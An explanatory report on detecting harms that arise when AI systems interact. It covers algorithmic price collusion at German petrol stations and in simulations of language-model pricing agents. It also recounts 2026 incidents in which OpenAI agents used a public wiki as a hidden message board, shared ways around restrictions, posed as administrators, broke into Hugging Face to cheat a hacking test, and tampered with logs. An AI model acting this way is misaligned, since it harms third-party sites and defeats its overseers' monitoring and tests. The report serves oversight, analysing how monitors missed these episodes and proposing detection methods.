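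Only one person labelled the test set, which the researchers had chosen to contain many examples of each behaviour. In ordinary traffic, where these behaviours are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. All versions of the detector were also poor at recognising claims of emotion.

In a staged release, engineers could use the method to compare the rate of each behaviour between the old and new versions within hours. But it detects only the eight behaviours on its list, and none of them covers a model that simply confirms a user's story of being stalked, which is close to the worst cases that Sharma and colleagues describe.

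Akpinar and colleagues want providers to add up the flags over time, because affectionate replies may be harmless individually but harmful in large numbers. In a collection of long conversations with signs of delusion, the flags clustered within conversations. But following one person across months of separate chats would require the provider to link that person's records, and Clio's research version avoids such records to protect privacy.

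## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Many German petrol stations began using pricing software in 2017. Economists found that margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) rose by roughly a third in small local markets where every station adopted it, but did not rise where only some stations did. Neither OpenAI's replayed conversations nor Anthropic's Clio can show effects of this kind, which arise when different companies' systems react to one another.

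The software is much simpler than a chatbot. Vendors disclose little about it, but their promotional material describes programs that train on past prices, costs and sales, then set new prices and adjust to the results. Vendors say that most customers let the programs run without human intervention. Many German stations adopted software from one firm, a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024).

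Two such programs, each designed only to raise its own station's profit, might both learn that cutting prices is unprofitable. Drivers would then pay more even though nobody had told either program to cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is an interaction-driven harm.

### How the researchers worked out who had adopted

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses prices from every German petrol station from January 2016 to December 2018. This record is unusually complete because, since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body, which passes the data to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Regulators introduced the system partly because they feared tacit collusion. However, no record showed which stations had bought pricing software.

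They inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of the accepted article by two of its authors, list four behaviours:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to a competitor's change;
- how it responded to sudden changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to changes in the local weather.

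For each behaviour, the researchers calculated an F-statistic for every week. The statistic is high when the station's behaviour before that week differs clearly from its behaviour afterwards, so the week with the highest value was the most likely date of a change. For example, a station that changed its price four times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day after that would have its highest value in June 2017.

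One such change could have many causes, including a new manager. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four behaviours changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition. Some would have met it by chance, but those dates would be spread across the three years. Most of the dates fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors' material suggests that the software became widely available. A separate paper, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022), describes the method.

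### How they separated cause from correlation

Stations that buy new software may have more skilled managers than those that don't, or their local markets may be changing. Either could raise margins even if the software had no effect.

The researchers dealt with this by using an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other influence on its margins. They chose the adoption decision of the station's brand, such as Shell or Aral. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, as brands did with electronic payment, and it makes that choice for all its stations without regard to any one manager's skill. Headquarters' decisions weren't public either, so the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

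Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the stations adopt the software at brands that promote it and a tenth adopt it at other brands. If margins rise by 0.4 cents a litre more at the promoting brands, the extra 40 percentage points of adoption must account for the difference, so adopting adds 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 cent a litre to a station's margin. This reasoning fails if the promoting brands did something else in 2017 that raised margins.

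As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality as a different instrument, since most of this software runs over the internet. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

### What happened to margins

According to the journal article's abstract, which gives no percentages, margins rose only at stations with local rivals, and in markets with two or three stations only if all of them adopted the software. The percentages come from earlier drafts and the authors' own summaries, and they changed over time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) was a working paper, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) revised. After publication, Ershov gave a further figure in the notice for a talk, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

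| Version | Average effect of adopting | Two stations, one adopts | Every station adopts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working paper, August 2020 | 9% where there are rivals | No change | 28% (two stations) |
| Draft, January 2021 | 9%, or 0.8 cents a litre | No change | 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre (two stations) |
| Summary of accepted article, June 2023 | About 15% | Not given | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
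| Notice for talk, July 2024 | Not given | Not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

Neither of the last two sources explains why one gives almost 40 per cent and the other 30. The difference between one adopter and two remained in every revision, and it is the result that is relevant to interaction.

In the 2021 draft, average margins and prices showed no statistically significant change at stations that adopted the software and had no competitor in their postcode. These stations' highest prices fell, so the software may have helped some of their customers. In postcodes with two stations, the average price rose by 4 cents a litre when both adopted, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank. Drivers would have found that hard to notice because prices often changed several times a day.

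### Why fast reactions can keep prices high

A station that undercuts its neighbour gains customers only until the neighbour responds. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 12 cents, earning 60 euros. One cuts its price by 2 cents, sells 800 litres an hour and earns 80 euros. When the neighbour matches the cut, both sell 500 litres again and earn only 50 euros an hour. If the neighbour takes six hours to respond, the first station earns an extra 120 euros, and it takes 12 hours of lower margins to cancel that gain. If the neighbour responds in five minutes, the gain is less than 2 euros and disappears within ten minutes.

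The German prices fit this account. According to Assad and colleagues, where both stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers take this as a sign that the programs were learning, since similar programs in simulations also take a long time to settle on stable strategies. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes the slow start to rivals that are still trying out prices at random. Such a rival does not punish price cuts, so a program facing it cannot learn about punishment. Since most adopters started in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018,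 the researchers could have seen only about six months of raised margins in a typical market.

### Why a trial at one station would have found little

If a vendor had tested its software at only one station in each market, the trial would have measured no change in margins, however many markets it covered, because margins rose only where neighbouring stations also used such software. Many statisticians would still approve of this design because it prevents interference between stations in the trial.

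Choosing stations at random would have worked little better at the start. In a two-station market, the rival of a station in the trial is also in the trial with probability f, the share of stations chosen. If margins rise by 3.2 cents only where both stations adopt the software, the average measured gain is 3.2 × f, or 0.03 cents when f is 1 per cent. Germany has about 15,000 stations, so such a trial would include about 150. If their margins vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2 cents, the standard error is about 0.16 cents, five times the effect. Even if every German station were in a two-station market, the trial would include, on average, fewer than one market with the software at both stations.

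A trial of whole markets would have needed far fewer stations. If the vendor had equipped both stations in each of 50 markets and compared them with 50 other markets, and margins had a standard deviation of 2 cents across markets, the standard error would have been 0.4 cents, one-eighth of the effect. The trial would still have had to run for more than a year. Two rivals in each treated market would also have had to adopt the same software together so that the vendor could see whether prices rose, and that arrangement might have interested a competition authority.

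Vendors had little reason to look for the problem, because they sell the software to stations as a way to raise margins. Clark and Ershov find it reassuring that their 15 per cent estimate is in line with the profit gains that vendors claim elsewhere. In a vendor's own records, the same rise would look like the software working as promised, much as OpenAI's flattering update looked like a success in the company's figures. The year's delay would look like the time the program needed to learn. If the two stations used different vendors, each vendor would see only its own customer's margins improve.

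The signal was in public data all along, but it took years to find. Assad and colleagues dated their first draft July 2020, three years after most adopters had started using the software and about two years after margins began to rise. The journal article followed in 2024, nearly seven years after adoption.

### Objections to the study

The weakest point is that the study inferred adoption from stations' behaviour without observing it directly. The 2021 draft used three behaviours and classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, while the accepted version used four and classified 20 per cent. At least a third of the draft's figure therefore depended on the choice of behaviours. Random classification errors would mix adopters with non-adopters and make the software's effect look smaller than it is.

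Errors that affect a whole brand would be more serious. If a brand's headquarters changed its pricing rules in the summer of 2017 without buying any software, all its stations might look like adopters. The instrument would not reveal the mistake because it comes from the same classifications. The broadband check helps, since fast internet has little to do with an ordinary change of rules. Anyone who raises this objection also has to explain why margins stayed the same when only one of two stations changed.

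Margins did not rise at stations without rivals, or at stations in two-station markets that adopted the software when their rival did not. Both groups should have gained if the software raised margins by better predicting demand or wholesale prices, without affecting competition.

It is harder to say whether the programs colluded. The 2021 draft mentions theoretical work in which algorithms push prices up without colluding, and other work that attributes high prices to correlated mistakes by algorithms. Drivers would pay more in all these cases, and the harm would depend on how sellers' systems interact. Whether the programs colluded would matter to a court, though, and the researchers write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm in the study. They also can't tell whether rivals used the same software or different products, so Clark and Ershov want competition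 authorities to carry out a census.

Other researchers have been cautious about the evidence. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the 2020 version "weak positive". *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that differences between theory and real markets may cast doubt on both the empirical evidence and the experiments.

### Whether the change could be undone

A station can switch off its pricing software at any time. But if the 2021 estimates are right, an owner in a two-station market who did so would end the 38 per cent gain in margins for both stations, so neither owner has a reason to switch it off first. The study did not follow stations that stopped using the software, so it can't show how quickly margins would fall.

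Clark and Ershov explain that firms that buy pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries, because tacit collusion involves no communication between them. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, wanted more monitoring and evidence before deciding whether the law should change. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The test would need to include a rival's program and run long enough for both programs to learn.

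A recent rule change shows that intervening in petrol pricing can make things worse. In spring 2026 Germany limited petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon. According to an AFP report in The Peninsula (2026), the government wanted to shield motorists from an oil price spike caused by conflict in the Middle East, so pricing software was not the target. Economists at two institutes, ZEW and DICE, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change and found that retailers' petrol margins rose by five to six cents a litre. One possible reason is that a station that cuts its price must now wait until the next noon to raise it again, which makes cutting riskier. Two weeks is far too short to see how pricing programs will adapt, since they took about a year to affect margins before.

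### Experiments with people and with language models

Laboratory work suggests that people can limit collusion by pricing algorithms if they stay in control. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and the researchers found only limited evidence that it encouraged collusion. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The researchers suggest treating this as a lower bound on the risk, because firms that believe the software is profitable would probably adopt it more often. German vendors claim that most customers let the software run without intervening, which also suggests that the experiment may understate the risk.

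Language models raise the opposite concern, because they may not need long training in the market. Fish and colleagues had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets over many rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt had a large effect on how high prices went. The agents followed competitors' price increases and cuts. Their written plans mentioned fear of price wars, and prices rose further when the researchers inserted that reasoning.

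*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which reviews such experiments, describes the agents as reaching high prices quickly. If agents also do this in real markets, a staged release could reveal the problem in much less than a year, as long as competing sellers get the agent. A provider might also find it by searching agents' reasoning for talk of price wars, which the German researchers didn't have as evidence. Such talk would be weak evidence on its own, because human shopkeepers worry about price wars too.

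Researchers disagree on whether mixing different models prevents collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that cared about future profits kept prices high, and differences between the agents weakened this collusion. A difference in model size alone did not help, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

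The evidence on instructions is also mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling the agents to avoid tacit collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the product's cost and below the level that ordinary competition would produce. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another study where a ban in the prompt failed to reduce collusion and an enforcement mechanism succeeded. All these results with language models come from simulated markets, so a provider that relied on such an instruction would still need to check prices in real ones.

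## OpenAI agents that used a public German wiki as a message board, 2026

In May and June 2026, thousands of AI agents left notes for one another on DseWiki, a public German website for software developers that had almost fallen out of use. The agents all seem to have come from OpenAI, whereas the pricing programs at German petrol stations belonged to competing sellers. OpenAI's logs should therefore have covered every side of the exchange. But a moderator of the wiki noticed the activity first, and four outside researchers were the first to make it public.

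### How the agents used the wiki

Anyone can edit DseWiki. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the agents' posts in late August and used the site's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit.

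The researchers concluded that the agents had to look up facts on the web in several rounds. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, the agents had far less time from the second round on, and some received questions that others had already answered. An agent that found a stored answer could reply almost at once, so the agents used the wiki to save results, links and hints about which questions might come next. Judging by its name, one page held figures on US construction wages.

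The moderator could not delete posts as fast as the agents wrote them. On 19 June an agent noticed the deletions, warned the others and told them where to find a backup copy. Some agents also shared ways around the restrictions OpenAI had set, and looked for security flaws in the wiki.

### Counting the agents and tracing them to OpenAI

The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that the investigators counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July. Other accounts of the same research give larger numbers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) mentions 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the 18,000 covers all the sites the researchers examined, and about 17,000 of them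 were on DseWiki. The smaller count may leave out edits that the researchers were less sure about.

Names are a rough way to count agents. One agent can post under several names, and two can choose the same one, especially one as obvious as "OpenAIResearcher", so the real number of sessions could be higher or lower than 3,103. The investigators' figures give an average of fewer than five edits per name, so most agents probably posted only briefly.

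About half the names seemed to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters report. This proves little by itself, because anyone can type a name. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. TechSpot adds that the researchers also found requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. The visits are better evidence, although some came from employees who looked at the site afterwards, and those don't show that OpenAI's agents wrote the pages.

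On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged on X that the agents were its own. It did not comment on the details, such as the researchers' finding that agents had posed as one of the site's administrators. Its acknowledgement covers the activity as a whole and does not establish who made each of the 14,666 edits.

### Internal runs, not customers' sessions

The evidence suggests that these were internal runs, since customers don't normally give thousands of agents the same questions and then cut the time allowed. On 25 September, Altman described a continuing review of agents' internet use "during training and evaluation" (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*), though he was not speaking only about DseWiki. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably in a test of their hacking ability, but a page about construction wages better fits the researchers'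 account of a web research task.

OpenAI has not said whether the DseWiki agents were in training or in an evaluation. The difference matters for its released products because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, while an evaluation leaves the model unchanged. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) suggests that the model may have learned the wiki's location during training, so that later agents started out knowing it. That would explain how so many of them found the same obscure site, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

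Training would plausibly reward an agent for looking up a stored answer. It is less clear why training would reward posting one, since the benefit goes to other agents unless the agent rereads its own notes in later rounds. If training did strengthen either habit, a released model could still have it.

Sharing answers would also have distorted an evaluation, by making the model look better at research than it is. An agent that copies an answer scores better than it would have alone, so its result depends on what other agents did. The same kind of interference distorts A/B tests.

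The case shows what copies of one model may do when thousands of them work on overlapping questions at the same time. It doesn't show whether released agents leave notes for one another, or how often, because most customers' agents work on different tasks and have no test to pass. Two copies of a new version seldom meet in a 1 per cent release to randomly chosen users, but they meet constantly in an internal run, where nearly all the copies are the same version. An internal run therefore gives a provider a chance to see how they interact before any customer has the model.

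### Who noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from Willison's summary of the investigators' timeline.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a UseModWiki practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A DseWiki moderator notices the posts and starts removing them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
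| 22 June | Edits stop |
| 1 and 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different subject |
| Some weeks before 4 September | OpenAI officials learn of the episode, according to Reuters' sources |
| Late August | The outside researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

The moderator noticed nine days after the agents first posted on DseWiki, but had no obvious way to stop them at their source. The public found out 103 days after the first posts.

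It is harder to say how long OpenAI took to learn of the posts. Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean it knew within about a month. But the run may have ended that day on its own, and agents were able to post again in July. If the "weeks" in the Reuters report were three or four, OpenAI's officials learned of the episode in the first half of August, about 11 weeks after the posts began. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known.

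OpenAI had already found a milder version of the same behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that on 25 May, a day after the DseWiki posts began, OpenAI discovered that an unreleased model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in an answer. The user had not asked for the upload. The incident involved one agent and one file, and could easily have been treated as an oddity.

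The outside researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs. They began looking for stray agents after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of public websites an agent might be able to write to, and used a script to check its suggestions, which included old wikis. The search succeeded partly because a wiki keeps its history. If the agents had used a service that deletes messages after a day, the researchers would have found nothing in August.

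### What OpenAI disputed

Before the researchers published their report, OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. OpenAI also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this, citing its own analysis.

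The most serious disagreement is about what happened inside OpenAI. Four anonymous sources told Reuters that some of the company's investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident were false, but this denial does not cover resistance from anyone else. Outsiders can't check either account.

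According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The second reason is a poor one when an effect depends on the number of agents involved. Three thousand agents sharing a wiki is the same kind of behaviour as one agent uploading a file, so a company that checks only for new kinds of behaviour will miss the growth. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report.

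On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such cases, with six examples, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the rules give priority to new mechanisms and to "meaningful changes in known behavior". The second category could cover a jump in the number of cases. In one example, which closely resembles the DseWiki case, models in separate training samples used one of OpenAI's internal software repositories as a message board while looking for missing files. They did not recover the files.

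### Why checking one session at a time could miss it

A reviewer who read the log of one DseWiki agent might see that it received a question about wages, opened several web pages, including one on an old wiki, and answered correctly. Opening web pages was part of its job. Another agent's log might also show four short notes, which could pass for the agent's record of its own work. To tell that the notes were messages, the reviewer would have to look at the sessions of the agents that read them.

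OpenAI meant these agents to read the web without writing to it, so a rule that stopped any session that wrote to an outside site would have caught the first post without aggregate analysis, provided it recognised the edit as writing. OpenAI's controls evidently did not, since the edits went through, and a check that relied on the same controls would have missed them too. Such a rule also can't be used on most released agents, because customers want agents that send messages, fill in forms and change code. For those agents, writing to an outside site is normal, and only the pattern across sessions is suspicious.

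The other methods in use would not have helped much. Clio would usually group agents researching wages separately from agents researching health, even if both were writing to the same wiki. In OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, a note left in one session would not reach another.

### Counting sessions by destination

A more direct query would count how many separate sessions sent something to each outside site that day and flag sites with unexpectedly high counts. It should count sessions rather than edits because a single agent can make a hundred edits.

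An alarm that goes off when three or more agent sessions send something to the same site on the same day would rarely be set off by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider runs a million agent sessions a day, and that 1,000 of them send something to an outside site. If each of those sessions independently picked one of 100,000 sites at random, each site would receive an average of 0.01 sessions a day. The probability that a given site receives three or more in a day is about 0.01³/6, or 1 in 6 million. Across all 100,000 sites, that is about one false alarm every two months.

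DseWiki would easily have passed a threshold of three. If each name was one session, the 13,000 edits in the busiest week came from about 400 sessions a day, and the remaining 1,700 or so came from an average of about 14 sessions a day over the other days of activity. OpenAI could probably have had an alert before the end of May.

Most false alarms would occur because real agents don't choose sites evenly. Thousands of sessions a day may legitimately use the same code-hosting service or booking form. The provider could list such sites as expected destinations, but agents could then exchange messages there unnoticed. Independent researchers later found more than 100 messages from agents on simple text-sharing sites, according to Fortune (2026), and a provider might well list those sites as expected too.

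Detection also depends on whether edits are counted by page or across the whole site. The DseWiki agents spread their edits over 4,584 pages, about three per page over the whole period, so a count by page would have flagged only the busiest pages. A large code-hosting site, however, is always busy as a whole, so only a count by page or by project could single out a message board there.

Detection takes much more work if the logs don't reliably separate writing from reading, as seems to have happened here. The provider then has to count every visit, and agents visit a great many sites. Suppose they visit a million sites in a day and misuse 20 of them. A query that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary site in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21 people working full time. If the query wrongly flagged only one site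 in 10,000, two or three people could do it.

One way to detect this kind of use is to count how many unrelated tasks lead agents to a site, instead of how many sessions do. It is harmless for many agents with the same question about wages to visit the same government statistics page. But agents with questions about wages, cancer rates and school results have little reason to all visit a German programming wiki. A language model could then read what the agents had sent to the flagged sites before any person did. This should raise few privacy problems in internal runs.

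The Business Times' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US census, SEC data* reports that most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by late September was routine research. The company had by then notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models might have affected. It expected the review to take months, which Altman blamed on the huge amount of data in the activity logs. The review covers months of old logs, whereas a daily count would have had far less data to examine at a time.

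A count by destination would still be slow to detect small message boards. Fortune reported that agents made nearly 30 edits to a school teacher's chemistry wiki over about two months. At that rate, the count would probably never reach three sessions in one day. A 60-day count with a threshold of ten sessions would almost never raise a false alarm by chance, and it would have caught this activity if at least ten different sessions made the edits. However, the alert might have come weeks after the first edit.

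The owner of a quiet site can detect this kind of activity much more easily. On a wiki with 20 edits in ten years, an automatic email after ten edits in one day would have been enough to alert the owner. Larger operators can notice too. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that Wikimedia discovered this itself rather than hearing it from OpenAI.

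## The Hugging Face intrusion and the records split between companies

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, also found OpenAI's agents on its servers without hearing from OpenAI. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI had records of the agents' sessions but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies worked out the cause on 20 July, when they compared their findings.

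### What each company could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. From the log, the company could tell which credentials the attacker had touched, which activity was a decoy, and that the attacker was a swarm of AI agents, apparently running on software made for security research. It could not tell which language model the agents used, or whether that model ran on a provider's servers or the attacker's own.

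*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face built the reconstruction partly from its own logs and partly from logs in a code sandbox (a sealed-off space for running programs) that the agents had used.

OpenAI's logs contained the missing information, including the task each agent had received. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were trying to cheat because they had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Without those logs, Hugging Face saw what looked like a criminal intrusion and reported it to the police.

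Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to agents exchanging messages during a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | | A second alert leads to a clean-up, but the leaders responsible do not grasp what the messages mean |
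| 9 July | First of the actions that the company later reconstructs | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into production systems | |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tells Hugging Face |
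| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

So on 17 July OpenAI was asking about the intrusion as a possible victim.

The link came from files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files, including two that Hugging Face already knew the attacker had taken. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, but this would have helped only someone who knew whose server it was. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face noticed the name.

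OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own systems, and those attacks set off the alert of 19 July that led OpenAI to those files. The attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but without them OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

The source was identified 11 days after the first reconstructed action, a week after the agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier alerts, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered a faster response. Those alerts concerned earlier runs, so they could not have revealed the intrusion, though acting on them might have prevented it.

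Part of the public account was still wrong after the companies had compared their records. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had published about a third party. An unknown outsider had set up the testing software that the agents used as a stepping stone and had labelled it CyberGym. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved. The label was weak evidence of who owned the software, just as the agents' chosen names were weak evidence on DseWiki.

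### How many agents took part

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises over six days and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says METR also counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

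These counts leave out the message boards of May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July.

The logs also needed checking. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents tried to trick the test's scoring software into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

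### Two cases that took longer

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September, two to four months after it happened.

In July, Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and found breaches of outside systems dating back to April. The oldest had gone unrecognised for two to four months. The Hugging Face case moved faster, partly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and said so publicly, which gave OpenAI something to compare its own findings with.

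The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened in tests, and no customer was using the agents. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. That is the company's own figure from one test, and a hundredth of a high rate could still matter across millions of sessions.

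The dates of the Medicare case don't show whether those agents were in a test or working for customers. The difference affects how a provider can investigate, because it can read all the logs of its own test runs. Privacy rules limit what its staff may read of a customer's session, and the provider may have deleted that session's logs.

### Searching a provider's logs for marker text

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account that runs it without waiting for two investigations to meet. They use marker text, which is distinctive content planted where an agent will read it. An agent that relies on a provider's model has to send that model much of what it reads, so the marker should end up in the provider's logs. The method works as follows:

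1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team. That body secretly picks some markers and places them in a message, page or file that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read them and sets a narrow time window around that moment, wide enough to allow for delays and clocks that disagree.
3. It sends the markers and the window to each provider, which searches only the sessions active at that time.
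4. Each provider ranks the sessions that contain enough of the markers. It can then warn or suspend the account, or hand over its details under legal process.

The narrow window keeps the search small. In a hypothetical case where a provider runs a million ten-minute agent sessions a day, about 8,300 would be active at some point during a two-minute window. The requesting body never sees the other sessions, and ordinary users do not have to register or identify themselves in advance.

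If the agent's operator (the person or firm running it) is not trying to hide, the marker can be a random reference code. The researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations and web server responses. Codes were less reliable when the agent's software shortened web pages before the model read them. When another language model did the shortening, the eight best of 30 markers each survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

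An operator trying to hide can have software reword everything before the provider's model sees it, which destroys the codes. For this case the researchers use markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a habit of speech. Software trained to recognise each property scores the sessions, and the provider looks for a combination because one property alone would match thousands of people. The results below are for five planted markers.

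| Setting | Markers needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Ordinary sessions wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible markers and alters every one it finds, without knowing which ones the authorities planted.

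With 8,300 sessions in the window, the web setting would wrongly match about 880, and staff would have to look into hundreds of innocent customers to find one agent. A stricter rule, with nine markers in a conversation and six needed for a match, would cut false matches to 0.2 per cent, or about 17 sessions, but would find only 79 per cent of the marked ones. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely, but is far too weak on its own to justify suspending an account.

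Hiding also has drawbacks. In a test with nine markers per conversation, targeted rewriting doubled message length and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, yet the search still found 84.7 per cent of the marked conversations. In the hacking tasks, software that stripped out anything that looked like an identifier cut the agent's success rate from 46 to 27 per cent, and to 9 per cent when the software was given information about markers. The agent ran on a small open-weight model, and a more capable one might perform better with damaged text.

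The evidence on hacking agents is thin. It comes from 15 practice challenges, and the false-match rate is based on 150 ordinary sessions, so a single match changes that rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material to analyze. The researchers acknowledge this and did not compare samples of equal length.

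### Would the method have worked in July?

Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after the agents' last reconstructed action, too late to plant a string for them to read. But the method also works with a string that the agent has already read, if it is long enough and unique within the time window. Hugging Face could have taken a file name or an error message that its servers had returned to the attackers, noted the time, and asked providers to search for it. The two matching credentials happened to serve the same purpose.

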